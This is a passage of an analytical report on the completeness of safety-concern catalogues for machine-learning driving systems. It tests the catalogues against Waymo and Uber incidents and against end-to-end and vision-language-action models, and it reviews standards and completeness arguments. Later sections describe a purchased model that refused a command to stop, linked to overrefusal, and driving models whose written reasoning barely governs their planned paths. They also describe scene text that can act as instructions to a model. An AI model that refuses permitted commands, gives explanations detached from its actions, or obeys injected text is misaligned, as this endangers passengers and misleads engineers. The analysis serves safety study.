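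The Tempe crash happened before either Bosch list was written, so it can't be used to test whether they would have predicted it. But the first list, from 2020, had no entry for misalignment. Its closest concern, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, fits the crash badly because jaywalking isn't rare. The crash could have been the reason for the misalignment entry added in 2024, but it was already public when Willers and colleagues wrote the 2020 list.

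### Stopped for the bus, then past it

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still have been crossing. Waymo told NHTSA that it had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and that a software release dated 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was obstructing the bus, and the car drove off to clear the way.

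The car had recognised the bus and stopped for it, so the problem lay outside perception. This is one of the more certain classifications among the incidents considered here, but the incident is hard to fit into a list organised by component. The rule about priority vehicles existed before the release and had not caused this behaviour, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. Only the combination was dangerous, and an engineer who checked either part alone could have found nothing wrong. Abrecht and colleagues assume a system that undergoes no major changes, so their catalogue does not prompt engineers to look for faults introduced by an update to a neighbouring component.

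Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs the event from video. It happened in daylight, in clear weather and on a dry road. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers.

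This incident also counts as a failure outside perception, because a person gave the wrong answer. But that classification is doubtful. Flashing lights and two extended stop arms in daylight are about as clear as a signal gets, and the software would not have needed to ask if it had recognised them with confidence. The cause of its uncertainty could fall under a listed concern, such as brittleness. On the other hand, safety engineers recommend that a system consult a person when it is unsure, as this one did. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause.

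In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the 2025 recall had worked. It did so because most of the incidents happened after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Earlier signs had also suggested that the August release could not explain every incident. Waymo's engineers had found the defect while studying "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that some had passed before the release. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations in a period starting in May 2025, three months before the release.

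Waymo's explanation may be accurate for the events it describes and still omit a second cause of the same behaviour. Anyone who builds a list from incidents faces this problem. Once they have a plausible explanation, they stop looking for others, and they file the events it doesn't fit under the same heading as the ones it does.

### Water and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. This failure belongs outside perception, because the car detected the hazard well enough to act on it but did not do enough in response. There is a small doubt about how certain the software was that the water was too deep.

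Waymo decided on a recall within four days. As an interim remedy it narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to limit where and when the cars may drive, so that they would be less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. This is a sensible quick response, but it removes a hazard from a catalogue's scope without solving it, and the hazard returns when the company widens the ODD again.

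The freeway cases are harder to classify. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars had not recognised the zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Prioritising the wrong hazard is a planning failure, while failing to recognise the zone is a perception failure, and Waymo did not specify on the form whether one or both occurred.

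Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day, as did all seven in the Bay Area. Because the cars run the same software, all thirteen entries into closed lanes may come from one or two mistakes, whereas thirteen human drivers would each have made a separate one. The number of events is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of failure there are.

Waymo updated the software in June to improve its recognition of construction zones, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the next filing that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. At the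 time of the recall, Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Failure to recognise a ramp-closure sign fits two of the fourteen concerns, insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD and unknown predictions for rare cases. In April one could perhaps have called the failure unforeseen, although roadworks are ordinary and these had been planned. By November the developers knew about the problem, had issued a recall and had tried to fix it. The perception part of the problem, at least, was therefore a listed concern that had not been adequately addressed.

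Waymo's two freeway recalls also show the company publicly widening the category of hazard. The first recall was about construction zones, and the second is about closed lanes. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes one of the events behind the second recall, in which a Waymo car tried to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo needed the wider category because a moving police roadblock need not have any cones or closure signs, so even a perfect detector of construction zones could have missed it.

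### What the tally supports

| Case | Placement | Closest of the fourteen concerns | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Unforeseen instance of a listed kind | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | Doubtful, because prediction, braking design and supervision also failed |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Outside perception | None | Fairly high for the events Waymo explained |
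| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Outside perception | Uncertainty quantification or brittleness | Doubtful, because the software should perhaps not have needed to ask |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Outside perception | None | Fairly high |
| Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026 | Listed concern with too little treatment | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | Moderate, because planning played a part |
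| Hidden police officer, May 2026 | Kind absent from the list | Brittleness | Doubtful, because the planner may have been at fault |

The table omits a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. She ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. If that is right, perception did not fail, and the question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly there. Federal investigators were still examining the case in November.

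Half of the six cases lie outside perception, but this share can't be generalised, because the cases were chosen for their documentation and five come from one company, Waymo. Waymo appears so often because it has 4,488 driverless cars on the road and has to file reports about them. The company says its cars are in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Depending on how the doubtful cases are classified, between two and five of the six lie outside perception. Even two is enough to show that a perfect list of perception concerns would leave some dangerous behaviour of these vehicles unaddressed.

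Only one of the three cases suggests a kind of concern that the 2024 list lacks, and a defender of the list can dispute that case. The other two fit existing entries, which supports the list only to the extent that they could have failed to fit.

It is hard to think of a missed object that would not fit one of the fourteen concerns, so this type of failure can hardly show that the list is incomplete. If the training data contained few similar objects, the concern about coverage applies. If the data contained many, the labels may have been poor or the network may be brittle. If nobody can find the reason, the concern that networks are incomprehensible applies.

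Suppose a failure in perception always fits a complete list, and fits an incomplete one 95 per cent of the time because the entries are so broad. Two failures that fit then raise the odds that the list is complete by a factor of (1/0.95)², or about 1.11. If the entries were so specific that an incomplete list would fit only half of all failures, the same two would raise the odds by a factor of 4. The percentages are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. Broader entries make a list harder to refute, but they also make each failure that fits weaker evidence that the list is complete.

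Abrecht and colleagues wanted to give teams a structure for their work, so their catalogue arguably need not mention traffic cones. A heading such as "insufficient coverage" does give a team a reason to ask what its data lack. This justifies the list as a structure, but it justifies the word "comprehensive" less well. A better test of an entry is whether a team that read it before the incident would have made the check that prevented it. After reading "insufficient coverage", a team preparing for freeways would have asked whether its images included roadworks, found thousands that did, and moved on without asking about signs for a closed ramp.

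This entry is probably too coarse by the paper's own criterion. Road authorities usually plan construction zones in advance, so a company can obtain the locations without relying on cameras, and Waymo's remedy in June included better identification of planned zones. Companies get no such notice of where a wheelchair user will cross. Because this difference affects what engineers can do, announced temporary changes to the road would deserve an entry separate from rare objects in general.

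However, incidents mostly contribute concrete cases to file under the catalogue's existing headings. Other companies could have used every case in the table to test their own vehicles, and the public documents are often detailed enough for that. An engineer who reads about the Phoenix events learns that cars drove past ramp-closure signs and can build a test from that. To identify which concern was responsible, she would also need to know why the software missed the signs, which isn't in the public documents.

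## Which concerns do newer driving models raise that the lists left out?

Public filings rarely include the type of network a car was using. The type matters because Abrecht and colleagues wrote their fourteen concerns for perception networks that stay within five limits, and newer designs exceed all five.

| Limit of the 2024 list | What falls outside it | Newer design that crosses it |
|---|---|---|
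| No feedback loop | Networks whose output changes what they see next | End-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a driving path |
| No recurrence | Networks that carry memory from one input to the next | Detectors that combine several cameras over time |
| Supervised training, including semi- and self-supervised variants | Learning by trial and reward | Driving models that developers refine with rewards after the main training |
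| Dense predictions (an answer for each part of the image) | A single path or sentence as output | End-to-end and language-based models |
| A fixed system and use | Major changes to sensors, their fusion or the intended use | Cars that depend on a general model from another company |

Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge in one sentence that end-to-end driving brings "additional learning paradigms and challenges", but they don't name them.

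A problem in a newer design may be an instance of an existing entry, a known concern in a network that the list excludes, or, if no entry describes its source, a new kind of concern. When it is unclear which of these applies, the test is again whether the difference affects what engineers can do.

### Errors that stay in memory

Many detectors process each moment's images separately, while temporal detectors keep a memory of where they found objects before. *ForeSight* (2025) draws this contrast, then proposes a network that detects objects and forecasts their movement together. Memory could have helped the driverless taxi that moved off after passing vehicles blocked its view of a police officer.

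*ExQuery* (2026) describes one such design. At each time step the network selects its most confident detections and stores their position, class scores and an internal description. It then corrects the stored positions for the car's own movement:

a(t+1) = T(t+1)⁻¹ · T(t) · a(t)

Here, a is the object's stored state, and T(t) converts positions relative to the car at time t into fixed positions in the world. If the car has driven 1.5 metres straight ahead, the position of a stationary pedestrian stored as 20 metres ahead is corrected to 18.5 metres. The network receives these corrected detections together with the new images.

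Memory can also carry an invented pedestrian from one frame to the next. As a made-up example, suppose a detector without memory invents a pedestrian at a given spot in 1 of 1,000 frames, independently each time. If the car reacts only to objects detected in three consecutive frames, it reacts to an invented pedestrian in about one in a billion three-frame sequences. If memory gives an invented pedestrian a 50 per cent chance of reappearing in the next frame, the rate becomes 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000. A safety argument that multiplies the error rates of separate frames therefore no longer holds once the errors depend on each other.

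*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports a measured case of an error that spreads between frames. The researchers kept the detections fixed and varied only the layer that combines frames. Removing the layer lowered NDS, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with its errors in position, size, orientation and speed, by 0.045 points, so combining frames helped overall. But taking an object's speed from its track gave worse results than calculating it from neighbouring frames, because when a track jumped to another object, the jump was counted as movement. If a track jumps from a parked car to one five metres further on within half a second, the parked car appears to be moving at 36 km/h.

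The listed concern closest to errors caused by memory is brittleness, which includes flickering detections. Memory suppresses flicker but can introduce the opposite error, a detection that persists when the scene no longer supports it. A defender of the list can answer that a network that takes the last eight frames as input is an ordinary network with a larger input, and that if it goes wrong, the training data did not cover that input well enough.

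This answer works well for a network with a fixed window, where a bad frame drops out after eight steps. It fails for a network that feeds its own detections back, because the same eight frames can produce different results depending on what was in memory. Testers who start every short clip with an empty memory would never see this. They need long recordings and perhaps a policy for when to clear the memory. Because persistent error requires these measures, it counts as a new kind of concern by the list's own rule.

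### From the cameras straight to a path

An end-to-end model takes in sensor data and outputs the path the car should follow, usually as a series of points covering the next few seconds. Developers mostly train such models by imitation, using a loss that grows with the distance between the model's path and the path a human driver took.

Training a model to imitate human drivers can reward it for ignoring the road. When a driver brakes for a crossing, the car is already slowing down in nearly all the recorded frames. A model that continues the car's current motion gets those frames right and fails only at the start, when it has to decide to brake. Researchers call this causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on something that accompanies the right action instead of on its cause. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models have achieved competitive driving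 scores with only the car's own motion and navigation instructions as input, and no view of the road.

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes planners' over-reliance on the car's own motion to the architecture, which usually gives the planner direct access to that information. The researchers added a branch that plans from the scene without it. They report much less over-reliance in tests on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives.

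An open-loop test can miss such a weakness because it compares the model's path with a recorded one and then moves on to the next recorded frame. A heading error of one degree would put the car 17 centimetres out of place after ten metres, but the next frame starts from the human driver's position again. In a closed-loop test the model drives the car, usually in a simulator, and has to continue from wherever it ends up. The road looks slightly different from there than it does in a careful driver's recordings, so the next error may be larger, an effect called compounding error.

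*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes much of the drop in performance between the two kinds of test to causal confusion. To reduce it, the researchers took more of the training signal from perception and less from the human driver's path. On Bench2Drive, a demanding closed-loop benchmark, their model had a driving score of 78.08 and an average success rate of 48.64 per cent. They call this significantly better than the best earlier methods, so the gap was still large in late 2025.

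Causal confusion fits the entry on misalignment of intention, specification and implementation. The engineers wanted a car that reacts to the road, specified a path that resembles a human driver's, and got a car that keeps doing what it was already doing. The entry already describes the source of this concern well, although the network plans as well as perceives and so falls outside the list's stated scope.

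Compounding error is harder to classify because it resembles domain mismatch, in that the data differ from what the car meets on the road. Engineers normally treat domain mismatch by recording with the right camera in the right region. With compounding error, the car's own driving creates the unfamiliar situations, and a new version of the network will create different ones, so recordings of human drivers can't contain them all. Engineers have to let the model drive and collect what happens. Because it needs this different treatment, compounding error is a new kind of concern, which Abrecht and colleagues had set aside when they excluded feedback loops.

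An end-to-end model can also remove the outputs that engineers used to inspect. If a conventional self-driving car runs a stop sign, its log may contain "no stop sign detected", while a purely end-to-end model records only the path it chose through the junction. A path is also harder to test, because it has only a few points to check and several different paths may be acceptable, whereas a network that labels every pixel of a one-megapixel image gives about a million checkable answers.

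Abrecht and colleagues already list incomprehensibility, so losing the intermediate outputs worsens a known concern rather than adding a new one. They also mention that designers can avoid the loss by having a network provide additional outputs for planning, and many end-to-end models still produce lists of objects or maps. But these outputs can show an engineer why the car acted only if the planner used them.

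### Explanations that the path may not follow

Vision-language-action (VLA) models seem to offer a new output of this kind. They combine camera images with language and often write brief reasoning before producing a path, for instance that the car should stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk. If the path depends on this text, an engineer could read it to learn what the car was reacting to.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether it does. They took four driving VLAs, left the images unchanged and edited each model's own reasoning before it produced a path. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, rewrote the decision so that it pointed the other way, or inserted a decision from another scene. Any change of wording can move a path a little, so they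 also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between matching points on two paths. The table shows D as a percentage of how far the path moved when the cameras were blanked, so 100 per cent would mean that editing the text changed the path as much as blanking the cameras did.

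| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | under 1% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | under 1% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 scenes |

In these tests, AutoVLA and ORION ran on nuScenes scenes, and the two Alpamayo models ran on a dataset from NVIDIA. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. ORION's path changed slightly less when the decision was rewritten than when it was only paraphrased. ORION's design helps explain this, because its planner receives an internal summary from the language model and not the written words.

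The last column measures whether the unedited path ended up on the side stated in the text. AutoVLA does very well on this measure, although a decision taken from another scene barely affected its path. This is probably because AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction such as "turn left", which can determine both the text and the path. The text can therefore match the path nearly every time without having caused it.

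In the Alpamayo models, by contrast, the text influences the path more, but the path ends on the stated side only about half the time. The measurement may partly explain this, because the models' reasoning often concerns a small swerve around an obstacle, and a car that swerves right on a left-hand bend still ends up on the left. Even so, the median end points after "left" and "right" were only one centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5, so the text gave practically no information about where the car was going.

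Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and behaviour are only weakly coupled. That is debatable for Alpamayo-1.5, because rewriting the decision moved the end of its path about two metres more than a paraphrase did, which is enough to leave a lane.

Other tests also found that the reasoning these models write isn't reliably connected to the paths they plan. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that ORION's path agreed with its reasoning in 96.5 per cent of cases where the text called for acceleration, but attributes this to correlation rather than causation. In a manual check of 126 of ORION's outputs, 14.3 per cent contained statements that contradicted each other. The Alpamayo models' actions were always classed as "maintain", whatever the text called for. This seems to conflict with the effect of edits on Alpamayo-1.5, though a path can shift noticeably and still count as "maintain" if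 the categories are broad.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models understand which objects matter. At a green light, for example, the light affects what the car does now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would affect it by stepping out, and a car parked off the road does not affect it. They put 7,285 such questions about nuScenes scenes to ten driving models and three general ones. Guessing would get about 46 per cent right, since 83 per cent of the questions had two possible answers and the rest had four. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more questions correctly did not tend to produce better paths in scenes that the researchers had hypothetically changed. A language model drafted the scene descriptions behind the questions, and human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of them,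 so the reference answers may also contain some errors.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) takes the opposing view that engineers can use the mismatch, because a monitor can check whether reasoning and path agree while the car is driving. If the text says "stop for the pedestrian" and the path does not slow down, the car can fall back on a cautious manoeuvre, even if nobody knows which output is wrong. Such a monitor would be useful, but agreement between text and path is weak evidence that they are right, because both may follow the same shortcut.

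Misleading explanations are probably a new kind of concern rather than a form of incomprehensibility, though the case is less clear than for persistent or compounding errors. An engineer who faces an incomprehensible network knows that she doesn't understand it and relies on statistical tests. Fluent reasoning can convince her that she does understand the network, so she may stop testing too early. The countermeasure also differs, because she has to test the explanations themselves, for example by editing them.

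Hallucinated objects are a weaker candidate for a new concern, although warnings about them are common. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) mentions phantom braking as a possible result. But *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (2025) describes hallucination in driving as perceiving an obstacle that isn't there or missing one that is, and ordinary detectors make both errors. In ISO 21448 terms, such an error is an output insufficiency, not the source of one.

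Newer driving models may also pick up biases from their language data. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) cites findings that fewer than half of the pieces of reasoning from one driving vision-language-action (VLA) model matched the scene, and that vision-language models answer driving questions from the wording and not the image. If so, collecting more images may not remove the bias. The existing entry on data biases still describes the mechanism.

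Manalu and colleagues also report a more reassuring result: the models' written reasoning responds to the images. For 425 combinations of model and object, they erased the object that the model had named as its reason from the images and ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. However, the test could not detect reasoning that cites objects that were never in the images.

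### Models that the car maker did not train

Many driving VLAs start from a foundation model, a large network that one developer trains on very broad data and others adapt to their own purposes. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York and the car maker Jaguar Land Rover, examines what this means for safety engineers. A manufacturer that trains its own detector can trace each image from recording to test. If it buys a language model, it has minimal control over the training and can't trace data on the scale of the web.

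Abrecht and colleagues mention pretraining under idiosyncrasies of the model building process, and they require engineers to justify such design decisions with evidence about possible side effects. A car maker can't easily justify decisions that another company made and may not have disclosed. The concern is old, but the list's way of handling it assumes that engineers can inspect their own training process. Leakage raises the same problem, because nobody can show that the training data excludes a public test set without knowing what the data contains.

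Feakins and colleagues also tested how purchased models behave, using Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a spoken command into a control command for the vehicle. They gave four models the same 30 commands, ten each for highways, intersections and parking. Some models answered in under 0.1 seconds, but some that do better at other tasks took many seconds. The entry on performance evaluation that ignores safety already covers slow answers.

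One model refused when told to stop. Feakins and colleagues link this to overrefusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests tends to decline harmless ones too. The test was meant to show that such failures occur, not to measure how often. This failure is worrying because training meant to make the model safer may have caused it. The refusal resembles the side effects of adversarial training that Abrecht and colleagues describe, so it falls under the entry on model building.

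Adapting a model can also damage abilities it had before. Chembu and colleagues found that driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on the questions about cause and effect than the general models that share their language component. They attribute the spread mainly to how developers chose the rewards in the last stage of training. Learning from rewards is outside the list's scope, but a team that had read the entry on model building would probably have thought to compare the model before and after adaptation.

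### When words become instructions

A vision-language model can read the words on an advertisement, whereas a detector treats the letters as texture. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in view reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 per cent. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) found that readable text in the scene could also change a driving model's decision, and they argue that simpler perception networks are not vulnerable to this.

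A driving model that mistakes text in the scene for an order raises a new kind of concern. It differs from brittleness, which concerns changes that leave the meaning of the scene intact, because a readable sign adds meaning. The network may even read the sign correctly and go wrong only in treating it as an order. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, but not words that are on the road anyway, such as a "STOP" printed on a T-shirt or a slogan on the back of a lorry. Engineers would have to teach the model which texts to obey, which is unrelated to making it robust to noise.

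Passengers can also give instructions. Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, argue that earlier ways of building safety cases don't cover the hazards this creates. They analysed SimLingo, a VLA that drives in a simulator, by considering each of its functions in nine situations, such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. An instruction to reverse that is harmless on an empty road could kill a pedestrian behind the car.

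A safety case for vision-language-action models (VLAs) must show separately that the car rejects dangerous instructions and that it carries out safe ones. A car that ignored every passenger would meet only the first requirement, and the model that refused to stop shows why the second matters. None of Abrecht and colleagues' fourteen concerns covers passengers' instructions, because the list was written for perception networks, which don't receive any. A team that reuses the list for a VLA therefore won't be prompted to consider them.

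### Generated scenes

Developers also use generative models to create or alter driving scenes, since rare situations are expensive to record. The list covers this use well, because its entry on domain mismatch explicitly includes synthetic data and applies equally to scenes for training and for testing.

Object removal in the experiment by Manalu and colleagues illustrates such a mismatch. They compared three programs that erase an object and fill in the background. Five people rated samples on a scale from 1 to 5, and the programs averaged 3.40, 3.65 and 4.61. Even with the best program, the researchers checked the results and discarded scenes with visible traces, such as the red glow of tail lights from an erased vehicle. This check can only find traces that people notice, and a network may respond to others.

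Altered scenes also need new driving paths. If someone erases the car that a driver was waiting behind, the driver's recorded path no longer makes sense. Chembu and colleagues therefore used language models and checking programs to produce 1,000 new paths, which were tested for collisions and for staying in the drivable area. They call these paths references rather than ground truth. The entry on labelling quality already includes algorithm-generated labels.

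A less obvious risk is that the scene generator learned from the same recordings as the driving model. If those recordings contain no overturned caravan, the generated tests are unlikely to contain one either, so the model can pass without being tested on one. This resembles data leakage, but the remedy is to check what the generator was trained on rather than how the data was split into training and test sets.

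### What standards and later lists have added

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives these designs little specific treatment. Its scope covers the principles of "established and well-understood classes of ML" and does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from sources that include safety analyses and weaknesses identified during operation. The existing text therefore allows a team to consider persistent or compounding errors in its own analysis, but the team has to identify those errors itself.

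The document does cover value alignment, meaning that the system's behaviour matches human values and expectations, but according to Feakins and colleagues it does so in only a few short sections. It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, specified values, reward modelling and robustness testing. Feakins and colleagues consider these measures incomplete for language models in vehicles. For example, one way to specify values is to tell a model in plain text how to behave, but the effect of such instructions in safety-critical use remains largely untested.

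A revision is planned. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a technical report that ISO's working group on safety and artificial intelligence started in June 2026. That report could show how to treat a vision-language-action (VLA) model, but it isn't clear from the title whether it will.

In September 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reported on a new international standard under joint Chinese and American leadership. According to the article, existing standards contain only general principles, while the new one is meant to analyse how large AI models fail over their whole life cycle. It names two concerns, the models' lack of interpretability and their inherent uncertainty, and both are already on the Bosch list. The project has only just started, so its analysis may still identify other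 concerns.

Researchers' lists have moved faster, though in different directions. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving System* (2025) traces problems from their origin in development to their effect on the road. In one example, weak safety alignment in a language model leads a car to break traffic rules to satisfy a user's command, a hazard close to the one in the SimLingo analysis. *DriveSafe* (2026) sorts the risks of driving assistants based on language models into four domains, one of which is business risk, such as unclear liability. It focuses on assistants' answers to questions about driving, so it is of limited help with a model that steers.

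Perception lists can still look much as they did in 2020. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) assesses limitations such as poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of robustness and lack of plausibility, all of which belong to the five categories of *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*. Such a list is reasonable for a single-frame detector. A team building a VLA with memory would have to combine it with the SimLingo analysis and the roadmap for foundation models, and would still need to add an entry for the model remembering a pedestrian who has already left the road.

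## What kind of argument could support a claim of completeness?

A team that has combined several catalogues and added its own entries still has to explain to an assessor why it stopped there. Saying that it could not think of anything else may be honest, but it gives the assessor little to evaluate. The team can make a better case by arguing that its categories leave no room for a missing concern, that competent people followed a sound method, that anything missing from the list causes harm only rarely, or that it knows of no gap and will close any it finds. Only the first is an argument for completeness of kinds in the strict sense. The others support weaker conclusions, which may still be enough for a safety case.

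### Every concern has a place

An argument by construction starts from how failures occur. If every dangerous failure of a trained network passes through the same few stages, and the list has a category for each stage, every concern belongs to some category.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes such stages for supervised learning. They largely match the chain in ISO 21448, but begin with its causes, which here are limits in the training data or the network's architecture. The main addition is a later step in the software, such as a plausibility check, which may catch a wrong output before the system acts on it. Burton also includes "exacerbating factors" that make the countermeasures less effective, one of which is that people cannot explain the model's results. Incomprehensibility therefore fits better here than under the 2024 Bosch definition.

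Exhaustive categories are easy to get. Every mistake in development happens before, during or after training, so three headings would already cover them all. But a set of categories can cover the whole subject while each category is half empty. In symbols:

C = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C_k

C is the set of all concerns that matter, and C₁ to C_k are the categories. If C = C₁ ∪ … ∪ C_k, every concern belongs to at least one category. A catalogue lists some part Lᵢ of each category Cᵢ, and the equation holds whether Lᵢ contains everything in Cᵢ or nothing at all. A catalogue can therefore omit concerns even when its categories cover all of them.

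Newer driving models already provide examples of this. A network may keep a pedestrian in memory after the person has left the road, a problem that belongs in the Bosch category for the network. Errors that build up as a car drives itself into unfamiliar positions belong under the open world or the data. The 2024 list, whose scope excluded such designs, had categories that fit both problems but did not list either one.

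The chain of stages can also start too late. Burton considers it essential to argue that the safety requirements have no significant gaps, but sets that argument aside, so the chain begins with existing requirements. Uber's engineers designed their car without considering pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, a mistake that came before the chain's first stage.

A defender of the argument can answer that categories narrow the search, and that engineers can fill them completely if the environment is small enough. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a comprehensive safety argument for a simple learned function, which researchers could build because they had chosen a simple learning technique and could determine the relevant properties of the environment with high certainty. An open road is far less certain, so the practical question is how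 much of that uncertainty a better description of the road can remove.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) pursue this in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*. They look for the underlying causes of uncertainty in safety arguments and suggest extensions to conventional methods, claiming only that these "may go some way" to reducing the gaps. The extension that bears most on completeness is a causal model of the environment. Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026), in *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, propose a formal model of the conditions, in the environment and in the system, under which the system can operate safely. The model combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in machine-checkable form, and they illustrate it with hazard analysis for automated driving.

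A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Glare makes a simple example (it is an illustration, not one of theirs):

glare = f(height of the sun, direction of travel, wetness of the road)

wetness of the road = g(rain, street cleaning, melting snow)

An engineer who works backwards from glare soon reaches low sun on a wet road, without going through the 390,286 pairs in the CV-HAZOP grid. She also sees that the road can be wet on a dry day, which she could miss if the ODD were described by rain, wind and time of day. She derives the dangerous combinations from the structure of the model, so she doesn't have to guess them one at a time.

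But somebody still has to draw the model. If its author never thought of sunlight reflected from a glass building, the equation for glare has no term for it but looks just as complete. A post from the University of York raises the similar question of how anyone would know that an AI system's internal model of the world is adequate for safety assurance. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* places this kind of doubt at the fourth level of a scale taken from the economist Sheila Dow. At the lower levels, engineers can express their doubt as a probability or at least judge how complete their evidence is. At the fourth, they can't assume that they know how the parts of the system and its surroundings relate. The paper classes the most severe form of this ignorance as unmanageable from within the system's own perspective.

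That judgement may be slightly too pessimistic for a causal model, because engineers can check what such a model implies. Suppose it allows only distance, light and partial occlusion to affect how often a detector misses pedestrians. If the detector then misses pedestrians twice as often in one district as in another when all three factors are the same, the model omits some cause. The check doesn't identify that cause, and it covers only situations the engineers have recorded. But a plain list of concerns can't be checked this way, so a causal model seems the most promising form of the argument by construction.

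### The right people followed the right method

An argument by process relies on who made the list and how. It must show that a team with the right knowledge used a method other engineers recognise, that the reviewers were independent of the team, and that a record shows everyone followed the method. If all this holds, the list is about as complete as one could reasonably expect.

The *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, the method that Schnitzer and colleagues tried on the driverless regional train, is a good example. The table shows its four steps applied to one concern, the robustness of the network that finds the track in camera images.

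| Step | What the team does | Robustness of the track detector |
|---|---|---|
| Initialise | Collects the concerns that apply to the system | Keeps "lack of robustness", because dirt on the lens or bad weather can disturb the camera |
| Decompose | Breaks each concern into goals that it can test | Argue that adversarial attacks are not relevant; show robustness under the conditions in the ODD; find no unknown weaknesses |
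| Derive verifiable requirements | Gives each goal conditions that are either true or false | A team of experts approves the argument about attacks; performance stays above a threshold for each condition, and above another on specially built data |
| Apply metrics and mitigation measures | Measures, repairs and measures again until every requirement is true | Writes the argument down; disturbs real images, for example by changing brightness and contrast; tests the detector on them |

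For the first step, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend starting from the literature, and they use a published list of 24 hazards. A team of AI specialists, safety engineers and people who know the application then removes the hazards that do not apply. For example, a project that uses no synthetic data can drop the concern about synthetic data. Any hazard missing from the published list therefore stays missing unless somebody on the team notices.

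Some concerns are hard to measure. For poor design choices in the model, Schnitzer and colleagues propose that at least n independent experts review and approve the reasons for the design, where n depends on how critical the application is. Adding reviewers helps less if they all learned the subject from the same papers. For example, if three reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a particular concern, all three will miss it in 2.7 per cent of cases when their errors are independent, but in closer to 30 per cent when they share the same blind spot.

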